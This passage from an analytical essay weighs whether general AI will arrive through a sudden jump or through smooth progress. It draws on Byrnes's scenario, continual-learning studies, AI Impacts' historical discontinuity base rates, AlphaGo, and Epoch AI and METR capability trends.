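In Byrnes's scenario, a small group finds a brain-like method while the rest of the world is focused on language models. He guesses that the method could be trained from scratch to human level on something like a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that language models needed in 2022, and he expects the training to take perhaps a couple of weeks. Once the method was clearly relevant to general AI, he thinks it would need 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. This stage would last two years at most, and a single training run might cover all of it. Tens of thousands of groups would already own enough hardware, so the scenario is an extreme case of a compute overhang.

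These figures imply a very large discontinuity. If the largest training runs have grown in step with the industry's computing, at the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, they are about 200 times larger in 2026 than in 2022. A method that needed a thousandth of the 2022 amount would then need about one 200,000th of today's. With effective compute growing 11-fold a year, that reduction alone would equal about five years of progress, even if the new system were no better than the best current model. If current methods were also more than five years away from matching the new system, the jump would exceed the ten-year threshold AI Impacts uses for a substantial discontinuity.

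Byrnes expects such a short interval between an unimpressive system and a superhuman one because of how he thinks a brain-like system would learn. Language models acquire most of their ability by imitating human text, so they become useful early. Such a system would have to work its way up, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to go far beyond it. Language models also raise the standard a new kind of AI has to meet before anyone pays attention. By the time it can do valuable work that language models can't, its developers will have solved most of the hard problems.

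Byrnes's argument for a jump doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He thinks an AI that could do excellent AI research would already have the general ability that matters, so self-improvement would only shorten the end of an already short period.

Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a smooth takeoff to name the obstacle that would hold such a system back for years after it had become impressive. Developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster or make more copies. If they needed more detail about how the brain works, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers that nobody yet knows how to use.

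One possible answer is that brains contain many mechanisms besides the main learning algorithm, and that reproducing them would take time even with those papers. A gigabyte is small by modern computing standards, but it can hold many separate tricks. Engineers could also combine a weak version of the new algorithm with a language model, or train it on far more human text than any person reads, which might make it useful long before it was superhuman. Byrnes thinks such imitation would add little that language models don't already provide. His case for abruptness depends on this, and evidence from the human cortex can't settle it, because no cortex has been trained on trillions of words.

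AI Impacts objects that few of the many simple things people have invented caused large jumps. It would find the "one algorithm" argument compelling if there were strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions tended to cause discontinuities. Byrnes offers evidence for the first condition. On the second, he concedes that sudden, hugely profitable breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

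AI Impacts would take the evolutionary argument more seriously if individual humans proved to be radically better than apes at abilities that evolution had plausibly been selecting for. It would also want evidence that this individual superiority, rather than the sharing of inventions, explains human success.

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to show that a famous problem with a million-dollar prize can remain unsolved just because it is hard. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The long wait supports Byrnes's point, but the proof is some evidence against his expectation that language models would remain research tools in the same category as a search engine. If they can help prove the Riemann hypothesis,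 they may also help find a better learning algorithm. General AI would then, in one sense, have grown out of current research, but its abilities could still jump when the new algorithm arrived.

### The last part

General AI could also arrive abruptly without any master algorithm. If a job requires many abilities, and a worker who lacks any one of them is useless, AI might be far better than people at most of them and still be unable to replace anyone. Once developers added the last ability, the system would be able to do the whole job, and would be superhuman in most respects.

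The "uneven skills" argument, as AI Impacts describes it, applies the same reasoning to particular abilities. A self-driving car must be safe enough in every situation before it is allowed on the road. By then it may be much better than a human driver at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common.

Against this, people can use the finished parts while they wait for the rest. Drivers had computer navigation long before cars could drive themselves, so driverless cars won't bring a jump in navigation. If AI can do a share *f* of a job in almost no time and a person does the rest, each worker's output is multiplied by:

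1 ÷ (1 − f)

An AI that does half the work doubles output per worker. One that does 90% raises it tenfold, and one that does 99% raises it a hundredfold. Economic output would therefore rise noticeably long before the last missing part arrived. Once the AI does all the work, human time no longer limits output, which then depends on how many copies of the AI the available chips can run. That could still be a large step, but it would follow several others.

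The formula assumes that someone can divide the job neatly between a person and a machine, which is often false. AI Impacts itself points out that a computer with very fast reactions but poor driving skills can't speed up a human driver's reactions. Some abilities are also needed for nearly every task, such as noticing that a plan is going wrong. Without one of these, AI may be able to take over only small pieces of work under close supervision, so *f* stays low until AI gains the ability and then rises a long way. The argument is therefore strongest when nearly every task needs the missing ability and people can't easily supply it for the machine.

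The last part might also bring something that has never existed before. AI Impacts notes that a new technology can start high on some measures. The first aeroplane, for example, was already 40 feet wide, with no narrower ones before it, but nobody cares about that measure. If general AI started high on a measure that people do care about, then a broader measure with a long history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump as well. AI Impacts knows of no general tendency for important technologies to begin this way.

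### Learning on the job

Learning on the job is a good candidate for an ability needed everywhere. A company normally trains a language model, fixes its weights and then releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that the model then learns nothing lasting from its users, even though it can read notes about earlier conversations. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, compares this to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

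Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this limitation explained why AI earned so much less than its test scores would suggest. He described a conversation between an AI researcher and a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the difficulty, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist will have a different small task next week. A person can learn each task from a few comments, but it isn't worth building a separate training program for each one.

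Patel also inferred from the companies' spending that they didn't expect to solve this soon. They were paying for elaborate exercises to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, and much of that work would be pointless if models could soon pick up such skills themselves. He considered the objection that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for browsers, but said most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, which no central training program can provide.

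AI that could learn on the job would have an advantage that no human worker has, because copies of a model could combine what they had learned. A lesson from one office might improve the work of millions of copies. Models already have very broad knowledge, so adding this ability could look a lot like supplying the last missing part of general AI.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this ability AI systems already have. It gives them sequences of related problems in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. In one sequence, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it makes fewer. A system that learns the layout should need fewer queries as it goes. The database is reorganised halfway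 through, so the system must also recognise that some of its knowledge is out of date.

To separate learning from ability that a model already had, the researchers ran each system both with and without its earlier experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without its earlier experience and 55 with it, it has captured 15 of the 60 points available, a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history of its work in view, gained 25.4%. The same model gained only 18.2% with a notepad it maintained itself. ACE, a memory system that keeps a "playbook" of lessons, gained 8.6% although it cost the most to run. Systems often reached a wrong conclusion early on and kept it despite being told that their answers were wrong.

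A gain of a quarter suggests that the ability is arriving gradually. That figure probably understates what AI can do now, since Asawa and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models. But the learning they measured lasted only as long as the history stayed available. The test doesn't show whether a model could work somewhere for a year and become an expert.

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field mostly treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, the text a model can see while it works. *Prosaic Continual Learning* is optimistic about this approach and expects notes, memory and longer contexts to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any fundamental discovery. Newer models already handle notes better, although Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, still tended to bring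 up an irrelevant note about an apple that Claude ignored. If this approach is enough, learning on the job will improve along with models' other abilities. It will probably be weaker for skills that are hard to write down, such as parallel parking, where a written description is useful but no substitute for having learned to do it.

Others are trying to change the weights themselves. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights and some graded mathematics problems. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model's best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three smaller models made no edit or damaged themselves. A few weeks earlier, a group at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016%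 of the weights of a much smaller model, and the smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. That is a remarkable gain from so few changes, though a stronger model made them and the task was narrow. The improvement in both experiments falls far short of what an employee achieves over years of work.

Patel himself didn't think learning on the job was the last missing part. He expected companies to make significant progress on it by 2030 and earn hundreds of billions of dollars from it, but then to discover that something else was missing. He admitted that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model like Gemini 3, which Google released in 2025, could automate half of all knowledge work. This is a general difficulty for the last-part argument, because people have repeatedly identified what seemed to be the final obstacle and then found others when AI overcame it.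 One of these obstacles may really be the last, but there is no obvious way to recognise it beforehand.

By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, as he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Eleven months earlier, he had found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

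### The AAAI survey

In early 2025, many AI researchers doubted that existing methods would be enough to produce general AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, and 76% of those who answered the question said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that simply scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

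The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% were mainly affiliated with a university, 19% worked in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and around 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose AI with a physical body. If the share who chose general AI was somewhere between these, the 76% is a percentage of about 150 to 260 people. They may have chosen the topic because they had strong views on it.

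The wording is also ambiguous, since "current approaches" could mean language models, deep learning or all of machine learning as practised in 2025. Respondents could have ticked "unlikely" whether they expected language models with better memory to succeed or thought the field had to start again. According to The Decoder, the panel behind the report identified weaknesses in areas such as long-term planning, continuous learning and structured memory of past events. Developers could plausibly improve all of these in stages.

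In the same survey, AAAI asked what share of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning methods that work with explicit rules and logic. Nearly 62% of respondents said at least half. Four months after the report appeared, OpenAI's language model reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad without any tools. One contest doesn't cover all human reasoning, but the result suggests that many of these researchers underestimated what scaling existing methods could do.

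In any case, the question was about whether scaling would work, and it didn't ask whether general AI would arrive suddenly.

### New ideas without a jump

AI research has needed new ideas all along, and most of them, such as the transformer and the reasoning model, have fitted into its steady progress. General AI could therefore require another such idea and still arrive gradually.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) applies this to people who think the need for a new paradigm puts general AI in the distant future. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If *a* years have passed since the last great idea, the chance of waiting more than *t* years for the next is:

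a ÷ (a + t)

The transformer dates from 2017, so in 2026 the rule gives an even chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. These estimates are very rough because the rule uses no knowledge of AI beyond those dates. But by these estimates, someone can think language models will fail and still expect general AI quite soon.

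Alexander also expects the change of method to be smooth. While language models keep improving with scale, companies have little reason to risk their budgets on something else. If that improvement stopped, they would spend a few months trying alternatives researchers had already proposed, and progress would then resume roughly where it had left off.

That forecast assumes that the first successful alternative will be about as good as the models it replaces. Byrnes rejects this assumption because different designs improve at different rates as compute grows. He cites the transformer and the LSTM, whose curves do differ. But Christiano estimates that the gap between them was worth only about six months of progress. To reach general AI on one graphics card, the next design would have to beat the transformer by far more than the transformer beat the LSTM.

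Some people looking for a new method also describe it as an addition to what current AI has partly achieved. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a well-known obstacle that he considers "totally curable" with methods he and Javed have developed. If he is right, the remaining three-quarters might still be developed in several steps.

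An important idea could still take effect much faster now than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer's invention and ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up. Companies have since built the data centers, so they could train a very large model with a new method almost as soon as they believed in it. Even a discovery that started out no better than existing models could then get several years' worth of scaling within months.

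## How often have other technologies jumped?

Past technologies give a rough idea of how often one advance brings decades of progress at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015–2020) examined 38 measures of progress in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. Twelve of the 38, or 32%, had at least one discontinuity that was both large (over a century of progress) and robust (a clear break with an established trend).

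The 32% is a loose upper bound, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. Its researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their website and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. They collected about ninety suggestions and had not finished reviewing around fifty of them by the end of 2019. The choice of cases also depended heavily on what data the researchers could find.

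The researchers compared each new record with the average rate of progress between the previous record and an earlier one, and chose a later starting point if progress had clearly sped up. The calculation therefore uses only information available to a forecaster at the time, although two forecasters might have chosen different starting points.

The twelve trends overlap a good deal. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces them to ten events, two of which account for five of the trends. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, broke the record on three closely related measures of height, and the steamship *Great Eastern* broke it on two measures of size. The other events were two Atlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop Atlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun, the first intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor.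 Jumps don't look rarer when counted by subject area, though, since nine of the 21 areas had a large, robust one.

In an average trend, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, but those jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. Similarly, if someone climbs a hill in 99 steps of one unit and a single leap of 16 units, the leap is one move in a hundred but covers 14% of the climb. The 14% figure is arguably more relevant to general AI, which is more like a particular height on the hill that could be reached either by an ordinary step or in the middle of a leap.

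In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps. Sempere judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia article, and 12 of them (24%) seemed to have had a big discontinuity. Sempere guessed that a third of these would turn out to be large and robust on closer study, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The earlier investigation slightly supports that guess, because it covered eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three.

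About 10% is therefore a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a technology will jump, if it is chosen without regard to jumps. Sempere raised this to perhaps 30% for AI, based on forecasting experience rather than a calculation. Grace also came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common".

### Four cases

Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive energy per unit weight. Grace (2015) calculated in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* that this measure had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times when the first nuclear weapons appeared. Eleven doublings would have taken over 6,000 years at the earlier rate. A fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of earlier progress, and the other trend lines tried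 there all give more than 3,000.

Nuclear weapons may not have brought a sudden drop in the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, an extra Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $335 million and had the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, or about $16,800 per ton. Including the whole wartime project raises the cost to about $111,000 per ton. A ton of TNT cost about $10,400, and enough ammonium nitrate to release the same energy cost $5,600. The comparison is rough because the conventional prices date from around 1920 and cover only the explosive material. Nuclear explosives eventually became much cheaper, and an American plan from 2013 implied a cost of about $400 per ton.

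Cost per ton leaves out much of what made the nuclear bomb important. If each aircraft carried ten tons, delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would take 2,000 flights, whereas the bomb took one.

The nuclear case is also an exception to Christiano's argument that investors will fund a cruder version first. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible until a few years before their use. Once governments took the idea seriously, they considered the weapons worth a significant share of national income. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that people discovered nuclear weapons only after they were already worth building. Nobody had built a weaker version earlier because nobody had known it was possible.

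The Atlantic telegraph was a stranger jump. Until 1858, a message between New York and London went by ship and took over a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the first cable's speed for a 140-character message 2,085 years ahead of the trend. But the cable was so slow that a 98-word message from Queen Victoria took more than 16 hours, and anything over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after six weeks. A permanent one followed in 1866, a further jump of 1,335 years.

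This measure ignored the telegraphs already in use on land, and the researchers expected such a narrow measure to make a jump more likely. A broader measure multiplies how much information a line can carry by the distance it covers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) reports no ten-year jump on that measure between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes both cables.

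Chess programs improved steadily. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays them against one another and gives each an Elo rating, which measures playing strength. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best rating never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump was four years' worth in 2008, partly because the association switched to faster computers. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on special hardware and wasn't on the Swedish list, but programs on ordinary computers also overtook the best human players during this period without a ten-year jump.

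The image-recognition program AlexNet did much to persuade researchers that deep learning worked. In the annual ImageNet contest, where programs label pictures, every team mislabelled at least a quarter of the images in 2010 and 2011. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this jump equalled three years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. All three estimates are below ten years, but the contest had taken place only twice before, so the earlier rate is based on a single year's improvement. AlexNet is therefore weak evidence for smooth progress, and the chess record is much better evidence.

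### What the jumps had in common

Jumps were most common in features that people valued but that were not a technology's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. AI Impacts put 16 of the 38 trends it investigated in this class. These averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years each, counting the less robust ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. It found no jump of over a century in the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job. Three trends that tracked overall value had no jumps at all, though Grace warns that these were especially hard to measure.

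There is an economic reason to expect this pattern. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but buyers would pay so much more for the gun that value per dollar would hardly change. Nuclear weapons roughly fit this description.

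Some jumps needed money and determination more than new knowledge. As far as Grace could tell, the *Great Eastern* existed because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a gigantic ship would be a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds. In 1918 Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was meant to frighten Parisians and wasn't much use for anything else. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun earlier if anyone had wanted one.

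Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic, where a technology has to cover the whole distance before its speed counts. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then became faster every few years without affecting the Atlantic record. The first to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace points out that someone following the separate trend for rockets could have predicted a similar jump from the first intercontinental missile.

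Jumps also tended to come with a change in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance only when they are cold enough, are one example. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record temperature then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. This pattern suggests that if AI did jump, faster progress would probably follow.

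Broad ability is the main purpose of a large AI industry whose customers test its products constantly, and jumps were rare in trends of that kind. But an AI system may need a certain level of reliability before an employer can let it do a job unsupervised, just as an aeroplane needed a certain range. Byrnes's undiscovered learning algorithm would be more like nuclear fission, a source of power that no one could predict from the existing trend.

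A jump equal to a century of progress at the previous rate would also be much harder in AI, because AI's trend is so steep. On the old explosives trend, a century of progress was an improvement of only about 13%, but at AI's rate of tenfold a year it would be a factor of 10^100. The frequency of such jumps in slow-moving technologies therefore probably overstates their chance in AI.

### One ship, four answers

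The *Great Eastern* shows how much the result can depend on the choice of trend line. There is no long record for ships in general, so the researchers behind AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compared it with the largest British warships. On an exponential trend, it was 416 years ahead in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity. But the warships' tonnage had been growing faster and faster, and another formula fits it well:

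tonnage = (1 ÷ (*c* × year + *d*))^(1/3)

With the values of *c* and *d* taken from the data, the expression in the inner brackets falls to zero in about 1869, and the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is therefore only 11 years ahead of the trend, the most that any ship launched that year could be, however large.

Sempere made an independent check in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, using length, and counted the years until another ship overtook it.

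| Measure | Comparison | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnage | Exponential trend | 416 |
| Weight | Exponential trend | 407 |
| Length | Wait for a longer ship | 41 |
| Tonnage | Accelerating trend | 11 |

The accelerating curve fits the past well but failed almost immediately, since it predicted that ships would become infinitely large in 1869. A good fit to old data is therefore a poor reason on its own to accept a curve that makes a jump disappear. Sempere found that the size of a jump also depends on the choice of trend in records for travelling around the world. Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend in travel time but 27.5 years ahead of the trend in its logarithm. The trend in travel time would eventually have predicted negative travel times.

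The choice of trend line matters less for the biggest jumps. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of every trend line the researchers tried for energy per weight, but whether they count as a jump at all still depends on whether energy is measured against weight or cost.

### Is there a fair comparison for general AI?

A reader of Sempere's post on the 50 technologies thought the approach was close to useless, because hindsight can make almost any change look smooth. The reader suggested asking instead whether a change was abrupt for people outside the field, who have to react to it. For example, European shipbuilders may have improved their ships gradually, but the result was abrupt for the Aztecs.

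Sempere replied that the list did count rapid progress as a discontinuity even where there had been intermediate versions, as with wartime radar. If some jumps had still been explained away, the true share would be higher than 24%. A similar problem arises when a forecaster watches only one measure of AI. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter, such as reasoning or writing software. If ten abilities each had an independent 8% chance of a large jump, the chance of at least one would be:

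1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 57%

The real figure would be lower if one model supplied all ten abilities, because they would tend to jump together or not at all.

A harder objection is that general AI has no close precedent, so the estimate depends on which technologies a forecaster compares it with. Comparing it with chess programs rather than nuclear weapons, for example, would suggest smooth progress instead of a jump. Sempere found big discontinuities in 24% of broad fields and 24% of narrower ones, so AI's breadth doesn't seem to make a jump more likely. People did the research in all of these cases, and Sempere accepts that the estimates may not apply once AI does it.

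The nuclear case supports this objection in one respect. By 1939 physicists could calculate how much energy a splitting uranium atom releases, which was a far better guide to the power of a bomb than a thousand years of data on gunpowder and TNT. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much ability a new AI design could add. Base rates are a substitute for that theory, and a figure such as 10% could be far too high or far too low.

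## Has progress in machine learning been smooth?

AlphaGo is the usual example of a jump in AI progress. In March 2016, this DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, years before many experts had expected it. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of algorithms found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a handicap of one free move for the weaker player. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo on a single machine gave the strongest earlier program, Crazy Stone, four free moves and still won 77% of the games. It was therefore perhaps five stones better, or about five years ahead of the trend.

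The ratings rose even more afterwards. DeepMind's Elo scale rated Crazy Stone at about 1,900 and the strongest AlphaGo of October 2015 at about 3,100. Two years later AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, reached about 5,200. If five stones are worth the 960 points that separated Crazy Stone from the single-machine AlphaGo, the rise from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Zero comes to about 17 stones. That estimate is too high, because a stone is worth more points between stronger players and DeepMind based the later ratings largely on games between its own programs. Even so, the AlphaGo programs may together have made more than ten years' worth of progress in two years.

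Much of this came from increased effort. Rémi Coulom developed Crazy Stone mainly by himself. DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper had 20 authors, and the strongest version used 176 graphics processors during play. Computer Go was the kind of small field where Christiano expects leaps, and DeepMind, which Google owned, had just entered it.

AlphaZero, which followed in late 2017, taught itself chess and overtook Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, after four hours of training. In a later match of 1,000 games it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a score of 57.45%. The difference in Elo points was:

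400 × log₁₀(0.5745 ÷ 0.4255) ≈ 52

Grace's survey found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, so AlphaZero was only about a year ahead of that trend. Its four hours of training are also less surprising given that DeepMind used about 5,000 specialized chips at once, since one chip would have needed more than two years.

### Faster since the first reasoning models

Language models give a better test than board games, because many companies have been competing to improve them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether their progress has recently sped up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used four measures:

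| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many benchmarks merged into one scale | Faster |
| METR time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time | Faster |
| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics tests of varying difficulty | Faster |
| WeirdML index | Machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code | No change |

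Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which would mean steady progress. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date best fit the data. The other five curved upward throughout, and the steepest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

A curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly, as the accelerating trend for ships did. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early part of the record and measured its error in predicting results over the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first forecast used only results up to June 2024. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a single point would change which curve did best, and whether it mattered if the data included only record-breaking models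 or every main release from the three leading companies. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

On the three measures that sped up, the pair of lines forecast best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Some of the upward curves also forecast well, so Epoch AI could not identify a precise growth rate. It also could not isolate the effect of reasoning itself, because companies began to use more reinforcement learning, and more computing while a model answers, at about the same time.

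How large was the jump in years? Epoch AI's data page for the ECI puts the earlier trend at 6 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with a score of 130, and OpenAI's first reasoning models followed 12 weeks later. The better of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6. By AI Impacts' method the discontinuity was:

(136.6 − 130) ÷ 6 − 0.23 ≈ 0.9 years

The full o1 model, released in December, scored 142.7, which increased the lead over the old trend to 1.6 years. Reasoning models are probably the most important change in method since the transformer, but this lead is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

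WeirdML is the exception, in that a single straight line with no speed-up predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on work under such limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

All three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can automatically reward a model over millions of attempts. They can't do this for choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good, and experts may still disagree. Companies have also focused on improving their models at mathematics and programming. The speedup on these measures may therefore overstate how much progress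 has sped up at other tasks.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has tried to test judgment more directly. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that AI is weaker at such work, but they don't show that it improves more slowly.

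### The record up to November 2026

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and giving the model the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, growing 3.3-fold a year. After METR updated its tasks in early 2026, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2024 was about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

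The latest estimate of the doubling time, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is almost the same, at 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Time horizons suggest one change of pace, around 2024, and fairly steady exponential growth since then.

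Individual results are too noisy to rule out small jumps. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval spans 13 months of progress. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so an upper limit was difficult to set. A month earlier, METR (2026) had acknowledged that few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models. The harder tasks added in November were meant to help.

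METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

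OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides a rough check from outside the benchmarks. It reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's own agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Doubling the task length lowered success by about 10 or 11 percentage points, and seven months raised it by 22 or 23. The agents' gain was therefore equivalent to about two doublings of task length in seven months, which is close to METR's rate.

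But the absolute lengths are much shorter than METR's. OpenAI's agents failed at slightly more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks when METR was measuring horizons of about a day. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a larger gap for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. These tasks take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after some adjustments, whereas estimates based on the ECI are 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the difference may be that METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can sometimes do the same job ten times faster. But Naam also finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. AI's ability to do long tasks some of the time may be growing much faster than its ability to do them reliably.

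The best score on the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Extending that line from o1-mini gives a score of about 161 for June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5. The difference of about 1.5 points is within the uncertainty Epoch AI gives for Fable 5's score, around three points either way, so it is not evidence that the pace has changed again.

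OpenAI's in-house version of the index shows a similar pattern. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Progress has been much faster since 2024 than it was before reasoning models. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, the climb from 130 to 162.5 would have taken about 5.4 years, but it took two, from June 2024 to June 2026. That put AI about 3.4 years ahead of the old trend. The lead built up over many releases, none of which was more than about a year ahead by itself.

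### OpenAI's pretraining loss

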